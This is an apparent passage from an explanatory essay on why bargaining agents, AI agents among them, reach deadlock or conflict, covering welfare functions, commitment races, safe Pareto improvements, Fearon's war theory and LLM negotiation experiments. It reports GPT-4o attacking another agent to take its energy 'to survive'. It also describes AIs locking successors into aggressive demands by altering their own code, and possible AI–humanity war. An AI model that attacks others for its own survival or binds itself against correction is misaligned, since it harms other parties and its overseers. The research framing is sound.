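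An agent may also take the risk knowingly. Suppose the bakery's agent thinks the café's agent will claim either £40 or £50. Claiming £50 is safe, while claiming £60 pays only if the café's agent claims £40, so the higher claim is better if the chance of that is above five sixths. An agent that puts the chance at 90 per cent expects £54 and accepts a one in ten chance of getting nothing. (It may also bluff about what it could afford to accept, which the next section covers.)

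### Two ideas of fairness

The agents in this example followed different principles, neither of which is unreasonable. Stastny and colleagues call such a clash normative disagreement. They describe each principle as a welfare function, a formula that scores an outcome by what all the players get. One of their examples is a lopsided version of Bach or Stravinsky.

| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
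| **Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

A utilitarian welfare function adds the payoffs, so it ranks Bach higher, with a total of 5 instead of 4. An egalitarian one uses only the worse-off player's payoff, so it ranks Stravinsky higher, with 2 instead of 1. If the first player is utilitarian and the second is egalitarian, they go to different concerts and get nothing. Nash welfare, which multiplies the payoffs, is highest when the players choose the concert by tossing a coin they can both see. Their average payoffs are then 3 and 1.5, which gives a product of 4.5, compared with 4 for either concert.

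This deadlock can also arise between players who aren't selfish. Suppose the first player is egalitarian and the second is utilitarian. The first now insists on Stravinsky and the second on Bach, although each would get twice as much from the other's demand as from its own. Their demands are still incompatible, so both get nothing.

Some demands conflict with every reasonable impartial welfare function. Suppose two players can agree on payoffs of (15, 10) or (1, 11), and the second player holds out for 11. A welfare function is impartial if swapping the players' payoffs leaves the score unchanged, so it must score (1, 11) the same as (11, 1). Both players do better with (15, 10) than with (11, 1), so any reasonable impartial function scores (15, 10) above (1, 11).

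In a symmetric game, every attainable pair of payoffs is also attainable with the players swapped. The original Bach or Stravinsky, with payoffs of (3, 2) and (2, 3), is symmetric. Choosing between these two outcomes with a coin flip gives each player 2.5 on average and is optimal under every impartial welfare function that Stastny and colleagues consider. Two fair-minded players therefore have nothing to disagree about, provided they can both see the coin and will abide by the result.

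### Learners trained apart

In 2021, Stastny and colleagues tested what happens when developers train agents separately on different welfare functions. The agents were small neural networks that learned by trial and error. In one game, two players moved around a grid collecting coins. Some coins gave a reward only if both players reached them together, and one player got more from these than the other. Each player could also take certain coins alone. The players earned the highest total reward by collecting every joint coin together, but an agent that disliked inequality would let the disadvantaged player take some coins alone.

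In the table, a score of 0 means a complete failure to cooperate and 1 means the best possible result under one of the two welfare functions.

| First player's rule | Second player wants the highest total | Second player wants less inequality | Second player accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Highest total** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Less inequality** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Accepts either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

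The scores of 0.12 and 0.92 come from the same two rules, given to opposite players. The agents cooperated until they detected cheating and then punished it, and Stastny and colleagues found that they sometimes mistook a different idea of fairness for cheating. This would explain the gap if the joint coins favoured the first player. A favoured player that wanted the highest total would punish its partner for taking coins alone. A favoured player that disliked inequality would allow this, but a partner that wanted the highest total would never take coins alone.

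The agents in the last row and column are norm-adaptive: they can follow different norms in different circumstances. Before punishing its partner, such an agent checks whether the partner is following another welfare function on the agent's list of acceptable ones. If so, the agent picks again at random from that list. Making either agent adaptive raised the score from 0.12 to at least 0.69. In the repeated concert game, the adaptive agents failed only when their lists had no function in common.

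However, an agent willing to follow either rule ends up following whichever one a stubborn partner insists on. A developer who expects flexible opponents therefore has a reason to build a stubborn agent. But two stubborn agents do badly together. Suppose that in the lopsided concert game the first player is committed to Bach and the second to Stravinsky, and each enforces its rule so well that its partner's best reply is to follow it. The first player can then get no more than 2 per round and the second no more than 1. Stastny and colleagues call this a trade-off between robustness and exploitability, and no later method has removed it. Two of those colleagues, Riché and Clifton, have since worked on ways to make deadlock less harmful.

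### How a demand becomes a commitment

An agent has a reason to make itself inflexible when its partner is flexible. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagined a buyer who is known by the seller to be willing to pay up to $20,000 for a house. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will not pay more than $16,000, and forfeits $5,000 if he does. Any higher price would cost the buyer more than $21,000 in total, so the seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale.

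Making an irrevocable offer fails as a tactic if both sides do it at once. Schelling described a culture in which the words "cross my heart" make an offer irrevocable. If two sides bargain by post there, the buyer may send a binding offer of $16,000 while the seller sends a binding demand for $19,000. The letters cross and there is no sale, although both would have accepted a price in between. Schelling added that an observer can seldom tell whether someone uses the tactic by calculation, by instinct or by accident.

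Crawford turned the idea into a formal model in 1982. Both sides make demands at the same time, and if the demands clash, each decides whether to back down. When they make their demands, neither knows how much it would lose by backing down. Each may therefore demand a lot in the hope that the other will lose less by backing down than by holding firm, and they reach an impasse if both would lose too much by backing down.

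According to *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, Ellingsen and Miettinen showed in 2008 that aggressive and incompatible commitments may be unavoidable if negotiators can attempt them only before talks begin and the attempts sometimes fail. A simplified example shows why. Two sides are dividing 100, and each can try to commit to taking everything, with an 80 per cent chance of success. If both succeed, they get nothing. If only one succeeds, it gets 100, and if neither does, they split the money equally.

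| | Other side attempts | Other side does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Attempt** | 0.8 × 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 50 = 18 | 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 = 90 |
| **Do not attempt** | 0.2 × 50 = 10 | 50 |

Each side does better by attempting, whatever the other does, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. When both attempt, both succeed 64 per cent of the time, and each side expects 18 when it could have had 50. The resulting breakdown is deliberate conflict, because both sides knew the danger. The crossed letters are miscoordination if each writer was almost certain that the other had not yet signed anything.

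People who can commit to aggressive demands don't always do so. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, had pairs of people divide €12. One player proposed a division and the other set the smallest share they would accept. If they failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing. In some sessions, responders could first make a binding and visible commitment to a minimum share. A selfish responder should have demanded €10, but responders demanded about half of the €12. When both players could commit at the same time, their demands clustered even more tightly around an equal split. By the late rounds, pairs lost almost no money in either kind of session with commitment, while pairs who could not commit still lost a good deal to rejected offers.

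A shared idea of fairness seems to have kept the demands compatible. But an equal split of a sum of money is an unusually obvious standard, and these commitments never failed, so the experiment doesn't test the situation Ellingsen and Miettinen considered.

### Commitment races

Some AI safety researchers worry that advanced AI systems will rush to bind themselves before their rivals do. They call this a commitment race. The argument runs as follows:

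1. An agent that visibly binds itself first gains an advantage, because the other agent's best reply is to give way.
2. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit early, before it has thought carefully or learned much about the other.
3. AI systems may be able to make firmer and more credible commitments than people can, for example by altering their own code.
4. An agent may not be able to verify another's commitment immediately, so two agents can commit in ignorance of each other.
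5. Some of these commitments will be incompatible, and neither agent will be able to withdraw.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict between AI systems, gives the example of two AIs that each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of a contested resource. Neither learns of the other's commitment until it is too late. As a precaution, each AI could commit to 60 per cent unless the other has made an incompatible commitment. But an AI might reject this exception for fear that the other would exploit it by demanding more.

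The main objection to the first premise is that committing first helps only against an agent that gives way to any commitment it discovers. Suppose an agent thinks 50 is a fair share of 100 and meets a partner that has committed to demanding 60. If the agent accepts with a probability just below five sixths, the partner gets slightly less than 50 on average and would have done better to ask for 50. Partners who know the agent behaves this way have no reason to race to commit first.

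This reply weakens the argument considerably, but it depends on the two agents having similar ideas of fairness. If the partner sincerely believes that 60 is its fair share, as the bakery's agent did, slightly more than one meeting in six will leave both sides with nothing. It is also unclear whether the approach works outside simple games. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally argued that an agent could resist pressure from a rival by making its own commitment before simulating the rival. In April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in that argument and fell back on the narrower claim that the proposed solution could stop a small overlap between demands from escalating into disaster.

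Nobody has observed a commitment race between AI systems on this scale. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that greater openness could help or hurt. If AIs can read each other's code, they can verify cooperative commitments, but aggressive commitments also become more credible and so more tempting.

### Making deadlock less costly

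Safe Pareto improvements are a proposed remedy that does not require the agents to agree on what is fair. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) considered people who send representatives to play a game for them and can agree beforehand to change the representatives' instructions. Such a change is a safe Pareto improvement if it leaves everyone at least as well off, however the representatives would otherwise have played.

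In the game of Chicken, two drivers could agree to toss a coin to decide who swerves, but if each expects the other to swerve anyway, neither will want the toss. Each also has a reason to say they expect this even if they don't. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, propose an agreement that both drivers should accept whatever they expect the other to do.

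| What the drivers choose | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| **Both dare** | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| **First dares, second swerves** | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| **First swerves, second dares** | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| **Both swerve** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

In this version, the second driver can also concede, which gives the first driver 8 and the second 0. The second driver would normally never concede, because swerving always gives it a higher payoff. Under the agreement, each driver privately writes "dare" or "swerve", then both reveal their choices at once. If the first wrote "dare" and the second wrote "swerve", the second concedes and the first pays it 3, which leaves them with 5 and 3. If both wrote "dare", a lottery makes them crash with probability 5/12 and swerve otherwise, for an average payoff of −2 each.

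Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the drivers have the same reasons as before for choosing either action. In both versions, daring is the better choice if the chance that the other driver swerves is above five sixths. The drivers should therefore play as they would have with the old payoffs, and no outcome is worse for either of them than it was before.

The drivers may still clash as often as before, but each clash does them less harm. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) applies the same idea to programs that make incompatible demands. Each program keeps its original demand but adds a clause that replaces the resulting deadlock with a milder outcome if the other program has a matching clause.

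Another version gives an agent a surrogate goal, something harmless that it defends as if it were valuable. Suppose a rival threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking a firm unless the firm leaves a market. If the firm's agent treats the rival burning $100 as equally bad, the rival can threaten to do that instead. If the agent then refuses and the rival carries out the threat, the firm suffers no harm. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried to make language models respond to both threats in the same way across 101 scenarios. Fine-tuning and a three-step procedure both worked much better than a simple prompt. In the three-step procedure, a model detected the harmless threat, translated it into the ordinary one and answered that in a fresh context. It also had the fewest side effects. The fine-tuning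 used GPT-3.5, an old model, and the tests did not show whether real opponents would switch to the harmless threat.

Making deadlock less harmful may also encourage agents to demand more. In the discount example, the mill could pay each firm £20 whenever the claims clashed, but an agent that would otherwise have claimed a safe £50 might then risk claiming £60. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects an agent that foresees such higher demands to refuse to take part. Agents may also disagree about which improvement to adopt, or may lock in their demands before considering any.

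### Language models making demands

Language models tend to make moderate demands. In Affonso's tests of the Nash demand game, Anthropic's models demanded 32 to 41 per cent of the total, and OpenAI's newest models demanded more. When models from different developers bargained, average demands ranged from 32 to 51 per cent. At these levels, waste probably came more often from claiming too little than from claiming too much, although some pairs may still have demanded more than the total. These average demands were unrelated to how often a model cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so an agent's willingness to cooperate in one kind of game is poor evidence of how hard it will bargain in another. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found similar moderation in responses to offers, with language models accepting most of those they received.

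Models also fall back on equal shares, which helps avoid deadlock but can waste resources. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), pairs of models shared resources for projects with different needs. Both asked for the same amount of a resource in 12.5 per cent of rounds, and nearly half of those rounds ended in a worse result than the pair could have achieved. Claude Sonnet 4.5 relied on equal splits most often and GPT-5 Mini least often. The models could have simply asked each other what their projects needed.

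The party that refused a deal may not be the one responsible for the failure to agree. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, had copies of Qwen3-Next-80B represent three groups. One representative requested a plan, another made the only offer, and all three had to approve it. In one game, a failed vote would leave the first group with 41 points and the other two with 42 each. The second representative requested a plan that would raise these to 51, 58 and 60. The first instead proposed one worth 77 to its own group, 33 to the second and 71 to the third, and the second vetoed it. The voting record shows the veto but not that the second representative had requested a plan that would have helped all three groups.

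The first representative may have been greedy, but its offer was also bad for its own group, which ended up with 41 points when it could have had at least 51. Ali tested whether proposers had overlooked which plans could pass. In 60 games, offers that helped everyone succeeded 6 times when the proposer saw only the payoffs and 31 times when it also saw how many groups each plan would benefit. The large increase suggests that poor foresight caused many of the failures, since the count gave proposers no new reason to be generous. But a proposer could have chosen a plan marked "3" without thinking about the votes. Even with the count, proposers did little better than if they had chosen at random, which would have worked half the time.

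### The role-swap test

The same demand can come from principle or greed. In the lopsided concert game, a first player that insists on Bach may want the highest total or may just want 4 points for itself. An investigator can find out which by putting the same agent in the second player's position.

| What guides the agent | Choice when Bach pays it 4 | Choice when Bach pays it 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Highest total** | Bach | Bach |
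| **Protecting the worse-off player** | Stravinsky | Stravinsky |
| **Its own payoff** | Bach | Stravinsky |
| **Its partner's payoff** | Stravinsky | Bach |

The test follows from impartiality, because a principle that ignores who the players are must recommend the same concert after they swap places. The division between the two positions has to stay the same, not the agent's own share. The bakery's agent claimed £60 because the bakery buys 60 per cent of the flour. If it would claim £40 on behalf of the café, it is applying a rule about purchases, but if it would still claim £60, it is just trying to get £60 for whichever side it represents.

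Ali's experiment comes close to such a swap, because the same model filled every role. Representatives who stood to lose from the proposer's favourite plan asked for one that helped everyone in all 60 games. When the model was the proposer and had only the payoffs to go on, it offered such a plan in 6. It evidently didn't apply the same rule of fairness in both positions, which is unsurprising, since it was told to get the most for its own group. Most other studies could not reveal such a difference. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) notes that earlier work on fairness in language models usually made the model a neutral planner, with no share of its own to argue for.

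An agent's expectations about its partner can distort the result. A selfish agent may choose Bach in the second position because it expects its partner to insist on Bach, and so look like a principled utilitarian. The investigator should therefore tell the agent that its partner will accept whatever it chooses. The investigator should also run the two positions in separate conversations, so that the agent can't adjust its second answer to match its first. The method could be checked on agents whose principles are known. *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026), for example, gave language-model agents opposing ethical frameworks taken from philosophical texts and had them allocate resources.

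A consistent agent may still serve its owner's interests. A bakery's purchasing agent always represents the bakery, so a developer who wants an advantage can train it to sincerely believe that discounts should be shared by volume. The agent would pass the test, and the bakery would still get £60 whenever the other side gave way. A breakdown can also be deliberate conflict even when the agent passes the test. If it knows that the café's agent will claim £50 and claims £60 anyway, it has chosen to lose the discount for the sake of its principle.

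## Costly conflict between agents that bear no ill will

An agent with no grudge and no principle to defend may still choose a damaging fight because it has correctly judged that fighting is its best gamble. Most of the theory about such fights comes from the study of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational leaders would ever go to war. War destroys lives and property, so both sides would have done better to agree beforehand to whatever settlement they eventually reach.

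Fearon argued that an explanation of a war has to show what kept the two sides from reaching a peaceful settlement, since some settlement should have been better than war for both. Historians often explain a war by showing that its leaders expected to gain more than they would lose, but this shows only that they preferred war to leaving things as they were.

### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 100, which they can divide however they like. If they fight, A has a 60 per cent chance of winning all of it, and the war costs each side 10. A expects 60 − 10 = 50 from fighting, and B expects 40 − 10 = 30. A therefore prefers any share above 50 to war, and B prefers any share above 30. Both do better than war if A gets between 50 and 70 and B gets the rest.

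The bargaining range is the set of settlements that both sides prefer to war. If the prize is worth 1, A wins with probability p, and A and B would lose c_A and c_B by fighting, the range for A's share runs from p − c_A to p + c_B. Its width, c_A + c_B, is the total value the war would destroy, so a settlement that both prefer exists whenever fighting destroys any value, however lopsided the odds are. The range widens as these losses grow relative to the prize. If A had a 60 per cent chance of winning a prize worth 50, and each side would lose 10 by fighting, both would prefer any share for A between 40 and 80 per cent to war.

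The calculation assumes that the two sides agree on the odds, that neither enjoys gambling, and that they can divide the prize finely. It also leaves out any pleasure in the other side's losses, which would narrow the range. Even when the range is wide, the sides can fail to reach a deal by making incompatible commitments, as in the previous section. Fearon's three mechanisms explain how they might fight without making that mistake.

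### Private information

Suppose A makes one final demand, and B must either accept it or go to war. War still costs A 10, but it costs B either 5 or 30, with equal probability, and only B knows which. If war costs B 5, B expects 35 from fighting and will accept any demand up to 65. If war costs B 30, B expects only 10 and will accept any demand up to 90.

| A's demand | If B's cost is 5 | If B's cost is 30 | Average for A |
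|---|---|---|---|
| **65** | B accepts, A gets 65 | B accepts, A gets 65 | 65 |
| **90** | B fights, A expects 50 | B accepts, A gets 90 | 70 |

Demands between 65 and 90 carry the same risk of war as 90 but gain A less. If A is rational, it therefore demands 90, and war follows half the time. Such a war is deliberate conflict on both sides, since A knew there was an even chance of war and B knew that refusing would start one. But neither side wanted the other to suffer. If A had known B's cost was 5, it would have demanded 65 and there would have been no war.

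If war cost A more than 20, or if the chance that B's cost was high fell below 37.5 per cent, A would do better with the safe demand and there would be no wars. A negotiator who doesn't bear the full cost of war is therefore dangerous. Suppose war costs A's people 25 but costs the leader who bargains for them only 10. The leader will demand 90, although his people would be better off with a guaranteed 65. Fearon set this problem aside to focus on states that act as a single rational agent, but it applies to any agent that bargains for a principal.

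A cannot reliably learn B's cost of war by asking. If A believed the answer, a B with a cost of 30 would claim a cost of 5, because it would then keep 35 instead of 10. A therefore has no reason to believe either answer. Fearon showed that in a game of this kind, costless announcements leave the risk of war unchanged, unless A chooses among demands at random.

Fearon's historical example is July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect because German leaders knew that Russia would say much the same whether or not it meant to fight. The German secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering" from St Petersburg.

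To convince a rival that it is willing to fight, a state has to do something that a less determined state would avoid. Mobilising troops can work because it creates a real risk of war, and a state that dreads war is less willing to run that risk. A rational state may therefore make war more likely to show that it is serious. It may even fight a war that costs more than the prize is worth to deter other rivals. Some historians explain the American interventions in Korea and Vietnam this way. An observer looking only at the immediate stakes could easily mistake a fight for reputation for spite.

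The hidden fact may also be about strength. Suppose each side in the original example thinks it has a 65 per cent chance of winning. Each then expects 55 from war, so no division of the 100 can satisfy both. In general, the range of settlements acceptable to both sides disappears when their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 1 + c_A + c_B. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at about half. Japan had better intelligence and knew more about its own untested army. But Japan could not correct the Russians' mistake, because the Russians had no reason to believe boasts about the Japanese army, and revealing Japan's war plan would have helped Russia defeat it.

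### Shifting power

Two sides that know everything about each other can still fight if they can't trust each other to keep a bargain. Suppose the prize now yields 100 a year for ten years, and the winner of a war keeps all the income from then on. A is growing stronger, so its chance of winning a war would be 30 per cent this year and 70 per cent from next year onwards. War still costs each side a one-off 10.

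If B attacks now, it expects 70 per cent of 1,000, less 10, which is 690. A expects 290. Both would do better under a ten-year treaty that gave B 70 a year and A 30, for totals of 700 and 300. But by next year A could expect 620 from fighting over the remaining 900, so it would no longer accept 30 a year. The most A can credibly offer B is all of this year's 100 plus the 280 that would be left after A took 620. That totals 380, which is less than the 690 B expects from attacking now, so B attacks.

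As Fearon put it, a declining side such as B fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not a later attack. The rising side may therefore gain by limiting its own growth. If A's chance of winning rose only to 35 per cent, A could credibly offer B 695, and B would have no reason to fight.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives a general condition for such cases. Fighting follows when the amount the rising side could secure by force grows in one period by more than the bargaining surplus, which is the total available minus what each side could secure by fighting now. In this example, the surplus is 1,000 − 290 − 690 = 20, while the amount A could secure by force rises by 620 − 290 = 330. The same condition explains wars over things that are themselves a source of power, such as a strategic hill, because giving up the hill makes the next demand harder to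 resist.

Powell also described how war can happen because peace is expensive. Suppose A and B each had to spend 3 a year on weapons to deter the other. Over ten years that would cost each of them 30, while fighting once to remove the threat would cost 10.

### The advantage of striking first

Fearon illustrated another commitment problem with two gunslingers. Both would rather live in peace than have a fair gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to do so.

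In the earlier example of a single prize of 100, with costs of 10 each, suppose that A's chance of winning is 75 per cent if it attacks first and 45 per cent if B does. A will keep the peace only if its share is at least 75 − 10 = 65. B expects 55 − 10 = 45 from attacking first, so it will keep the peace only if A's share is at most 55. No division satisfies both. With a smaller first-strike advantage, say 65 per cent for A if it attacks first and 55 per cent if B does, the range of shares for A that keep the peace shrinks to between 55 and 65.

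Reassurance would be enough for the hunters who took hares out of doubt, but it doesn't help in the 75 and 45 per cent case. That case is closer to a Prisoner's Dilemma, because under any division at least one side gains by attacking, even if it is certain that the other is peaceful. Fearon thought that two states could easily solve a pure Stag Hunt by talking, and that first-strike advantages large enough to rule out every peaceful division are rare. European leaders in 1914 held extreme views about the value of striking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. In most cases, such advantages probably just narrow the range of peaceful divisions, which leaves less room for other mistakes.

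### Prizes that cannot be divided

Fearon's remaining mechanism is indivisibility, as when two states dispute a throne that only one candidate can occupy. He doubted it explained many wars. States can usually trade one issue for another or pay each other, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana and Alaska. They could also draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done to divide up construction contracts. Fearon suspected that when states don't do these things, domestic politics is usually the reason.

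Powell went further and argued that indivisibility is not a separate cause of war. When two sides fight over a prize that can't be divided, each has some chance of winning it, but both suffer losses from the fighting. As with the holy site described earlier, both would do better to draw lots with the same odds and avoid those losses.

Whichever side loses the draw can still gain by fighting. With the odds and costs of the original example, A could expect 50 from fighting and B could expect 30. Unless something binds the loser to the result, it will fight, and both sides know this beforehand. Powell compared the draw to arbitration of a contract dispute, which saves both parties the cost of a trial only if they must accept the result. He concluded that Fearon's list has two entries, private information and commitment problems.

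The argument is convincing, and it changes the remedy. The agreement must deter the loser from attacking, which a clever way to share the prize will not do on its own. If each side left a deposit of more than 50 with a trusted third party and forfeited it by attacking after the draw, neither would gain by breaking the agreement.

Powell mentions coordination failure as another possible explanation, in which the players settle on an equilibrium with fighting although a peaceful one exists. He considers this explanation weak unless it comes with a theory of why they would choose the worse equilibrium. The weakest-link experiments show at least that groups of people do end up in worse equilibria when better ones exist.

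In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies this model to a possible war between humanity and AI systems of roughly equal power. He argues that both kinds of problem would be unusually severe because AI capabilities are hard to measure and may grow in sudden jumps.

### Tests in the laboratory

An experiment can change one feature of a game and hold the rest fixed, which historians can't do with a case like 1914. Tingley (2011), in *The Dark Side of the Future*, tested the argument about shifting power with 72 people, half in each version of a game. One player, the proposer, offered the other, the responder, a share of a prize worth one point, or a dollar. If the responder rejected the offer, both paid 0.2 points and a lottery decided who owned the prize for the rest of the game. The proposer's chance of winning that lottery was 30 per cent in the first round and 70 per cent afterwards.

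The two versions differed in how likely the game was to continue after each round. With a 30 per cent chance of continuing, a rational responder should accept a first offer of 0.73 or more, because the bad later rounds will probably never happen. With a 70 per cent chance, the responder should reject every first offer, even an offer of the whole prize.

Among players who had already played the game once with a series of partners, responders rejected 51 per cent of first offers in the short version and 63 per cent in the long one. That difference could fairly easily be chance (p = 0.08). Excluding the rare offers of less than half, which nearly everyone rejected, the rates were 45 and 61 per cent, which is stronger evidence of a difference. A longer future usually helps people cooperate, but here it made them fight more, because a responder who accepted would be the weaker party for longer.

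The levels of rejection fit the theory much less well. In the short version, rational players would have had no rejections. The mismatch arose partly because proposers were too greedy. They offered 0.63 on average, which a responder who should hold out for 0.73 would rationally reject. But more than a third of responders in the long version accepted offers they should have refused, so the players were not simply calculating their best move.

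Quek (2017), in *Rationalist Experiments on War*, compared the two mechanisms and found that the commitment problem sharply increased conflict. When power was shifting, adding private information made no significant difference. Private information may still cause conflict in other settings, because the shift in power may already have given these players enough reason to fight. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) found that high fighting costs almost eliminated preventive wars when the rising side made a large enough first offer. That matches the theory, in which higher costs widen the range of settlements both sides prefer to fighting, and a generous early offer compensates the declining side.

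### What the model cannot explain

In *War Is in the Error Term*, Gartzke (1999) argued that if Fearon is right about private information, nobody can predict which disputes will end in war. In the earlier example, A demands 90 every time, and war depends on whether B's cost is 5 or 30. An observer who knows only what A knows can do no better than a coin toss. If a visible sign revealed B's cost, A would see it too and adjust its demand, avoiding war. Uncertainty is therefore necessary for such wars but not sufficient, because the same uncertainty exists in disputes that end peacefully.

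This is a fair limit on forecasting, but it matters less for working out why a past failure happened. Gartzke accepts that someone with access to the private information might predict individual wars, and that the model can still show which conditions make war more or less likely. An experimenter who assigns B's cost has that access. If B fights when its cost is 5 and gives in when it is 30, private information explains the pattern well. If B fights just as often when its cost is 30, the fighting has some other cause.

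Gartzke was also sceptical about commitment problems. If A attacks a rising B and cripples it, A becomes the side that can't promise to be moderate, so it is unclear why the war would ever stop. He inferred that such wars must be fought to the finish, and that leaders who foresee this will nearly always avoid them. Powell later cited evidence suggesting that long wars are not so rare. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. Private information explains these long wars poorly, since after a few years of fighting each side has a good idea of what the other can do.

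Powell's other example is the lead-up to the Second World War. In the 1930s Britain was unsure what Hitler wanted and made concessions partly in the hope of satisfying him. It went to war once it had become confident that he was an opponent it was unwilling to satisfy. If uncertainty had been the underlying problem, learning more should have made a settlement easier. When two sides become more likely to fight as they learn the truth about each other, private information is probably not the main cause.

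A more basic objection is that leaders are not rational. The historian Geoffrey Blainey blamed many wars on optimism on both sides, which he traced to national moods and to advisers who tell leaders what they want to hear. Even without such biases, two careful analysts can study the same armies and disagree about which would win. Under Fearon's strict definition of rationality, such a disagreement is an error, because rational agents with the same information must agree on the odds.

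Fearon called such errors entirely plausible, but argued that nobody can test misperception against rational calculation without first knowing what rational calculation would produce. That is reasonable, but showing how a war could have been rational doesn't show that it was. A war that starts because both sides overrate their chances is still deliberate conflict, since each knows that fighting is costly, but a capability failure helped to cause it. One way to separate the explanations is to give both sides the same verified facts. If private information caused the disagreement, their estimates should now agree. If each still expects to win, at least one of them is misjudging the evidence.

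### How much breakdown rational play would produce

When a game is simple enough to solve, researchers can calculate how often rational players would fail and compare that with how often real players do. Liang and Xu (2026) did this in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* for language models bargaining over a supply contract, much like the bakery buying from the mill.

A seller and a buyer had to agree on a quantity and a total payment. Each unit cost the seller 30 to make, and the buyer could resell it for 60. The buyer knew whether average demand would be 80 units or 40, while the seller knew only that the two were equally likely. They took turns making offers, with messages, for up to ten rounds. If they failed to agree, both got nothing. Each extra round also reduced the value of a deal to each side by a percentage stated in the prompt, which ranged from 10 to 60 per cent.

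The benchmark was a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each player chooses its best reply given its beliefs and updates those beliefs by the rules of probability as offers come in. Some delay is rational when the seller moves first. The seller proposes a contract that a buyer with high demand accepts at once. A buyer with low demand rejects it and makes a counteroffer in the second round, from which the seller learns that demand is low. When the buyer moves first, the two agree immediately in equilibrium.

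Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each bargained with copies of themselves, in 2,160 negotiations altogether.

| | Language models | Rational benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| **Negotiations that ended in agreement** | 98.9% | 100% |
| **Average number of rounds** | 2.98 | 1.25 |
| **Share of possible value, ignoring delay** | 95.4% | 100% |
| **Share of possible value, counting delay** | 66.2% | 96.4% |

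Counting delay, the models lost 33.8 per cent of the available value. The benchmark loss, for rational players when the buyer has the same secret, is 3.6 per cent. The buyer's secret therefore doesn't explain the other 30 points, about nine tenths of the loss.

The same reasoning applies to the 24 negotiations that ended without a deal. Rational players would have had no failures in this game, so even a failure rate of 1.1 per cent is higher than rational play would produce. In the earlier example with a single final demand, rational players fight half the time. Researchers can therefore infer little about the cause of breakdowns from their rate until they work out the rate that rational play would produce in the same game.

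The excess failures and the excess delay probably have different causes. By the reported rates, about 23 of the 24 failures came from the weakest tier of models, such as GPT-4o-mini. Those models also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, while the strongest tier never did, which suggests that the weaker models lacked skill. The strongest models, which included GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro, always reached agreement but took the longest, averaging 3.25 rounds. Liang and Xu think they were searching for a better contract by making proposals and learning from the rejections.

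The cost of delay may also be overstated, since a round between language models takes seconds and few firms would lose 10 per cent of a deal's value by waiting for one. Liang and Xu treat the discounted figure as a stress test. The models took more than twice as many rounds as the benchmark even though they were told that delay was expensive, but a firm that used them might lose only the 4.6 per cent that doesn't depend on time.

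A benchmark of this kind also can't show which of two agents was at fault. Equilibrium play is the best reply to a partner who also plays the equilibrium. If the partner makes poor offers instead, a rational agent may have good reason to refuse several of them, and it will then look as slow as its partner. Many bargaining games also have several equilibria with different amounts of delay, so the measured excess delay can depend on which equilibrium the researcher chose.

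## Aggression and the wish to harm

An attack does not prove that the attacker wanted to hurt anyone. In one experiment in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), two language-model agents were running out of energy, and each could share energy with the other or attack to take it. OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials. One attacker told the other agent, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." This was deliberate conflict, but the agent's stated aim was to get energy, and it would have had no reason to attack if it had found some elsewhere.

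GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7 per cent when the prompt called the situation a game. Five other models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, never attacked under either prompt. All these rates are multiples of one sixth, so each may come from as few as six trials.

### Kinds of aggression

People use "aggression" for at least four things: taking something by force, threatening harm to extract a concession, striking first out of fear, and harming others for its own sake (spite). Two related motives are unwillingness to forgive and the wish to come out ahead. Only some of these involve a hostile preference.

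| Kind of aggression | What the agent is after | Hostile preference? |
|---|---|---|
| **Taking by force** | Something the other has | No |
| **Threat or extortion** | A concession | No |
| **Striking first out of fear** | Safety from attack | No |
| **Spite** | The other's loss | Yes |
| **Unforgivingness** | Punishment for refusing its terms | Yes, once the other has refused |
| **Wish to come out ahead** | A bigger lead | Yes, unless the lead is a means to something else |

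A threat can succeed without harming anyone. Suppose the café's agent threatens to post bad reviews of the bakery unless the bakery gives up its Tuesday slot. Posting them would cost the café £5 in time and the bakery £40 in sales. The café posts nothing if the bakery gives in. If the bakery refuses, a café that cares only about its own money has no reason to spend the £5, except to make its next threat more believable.

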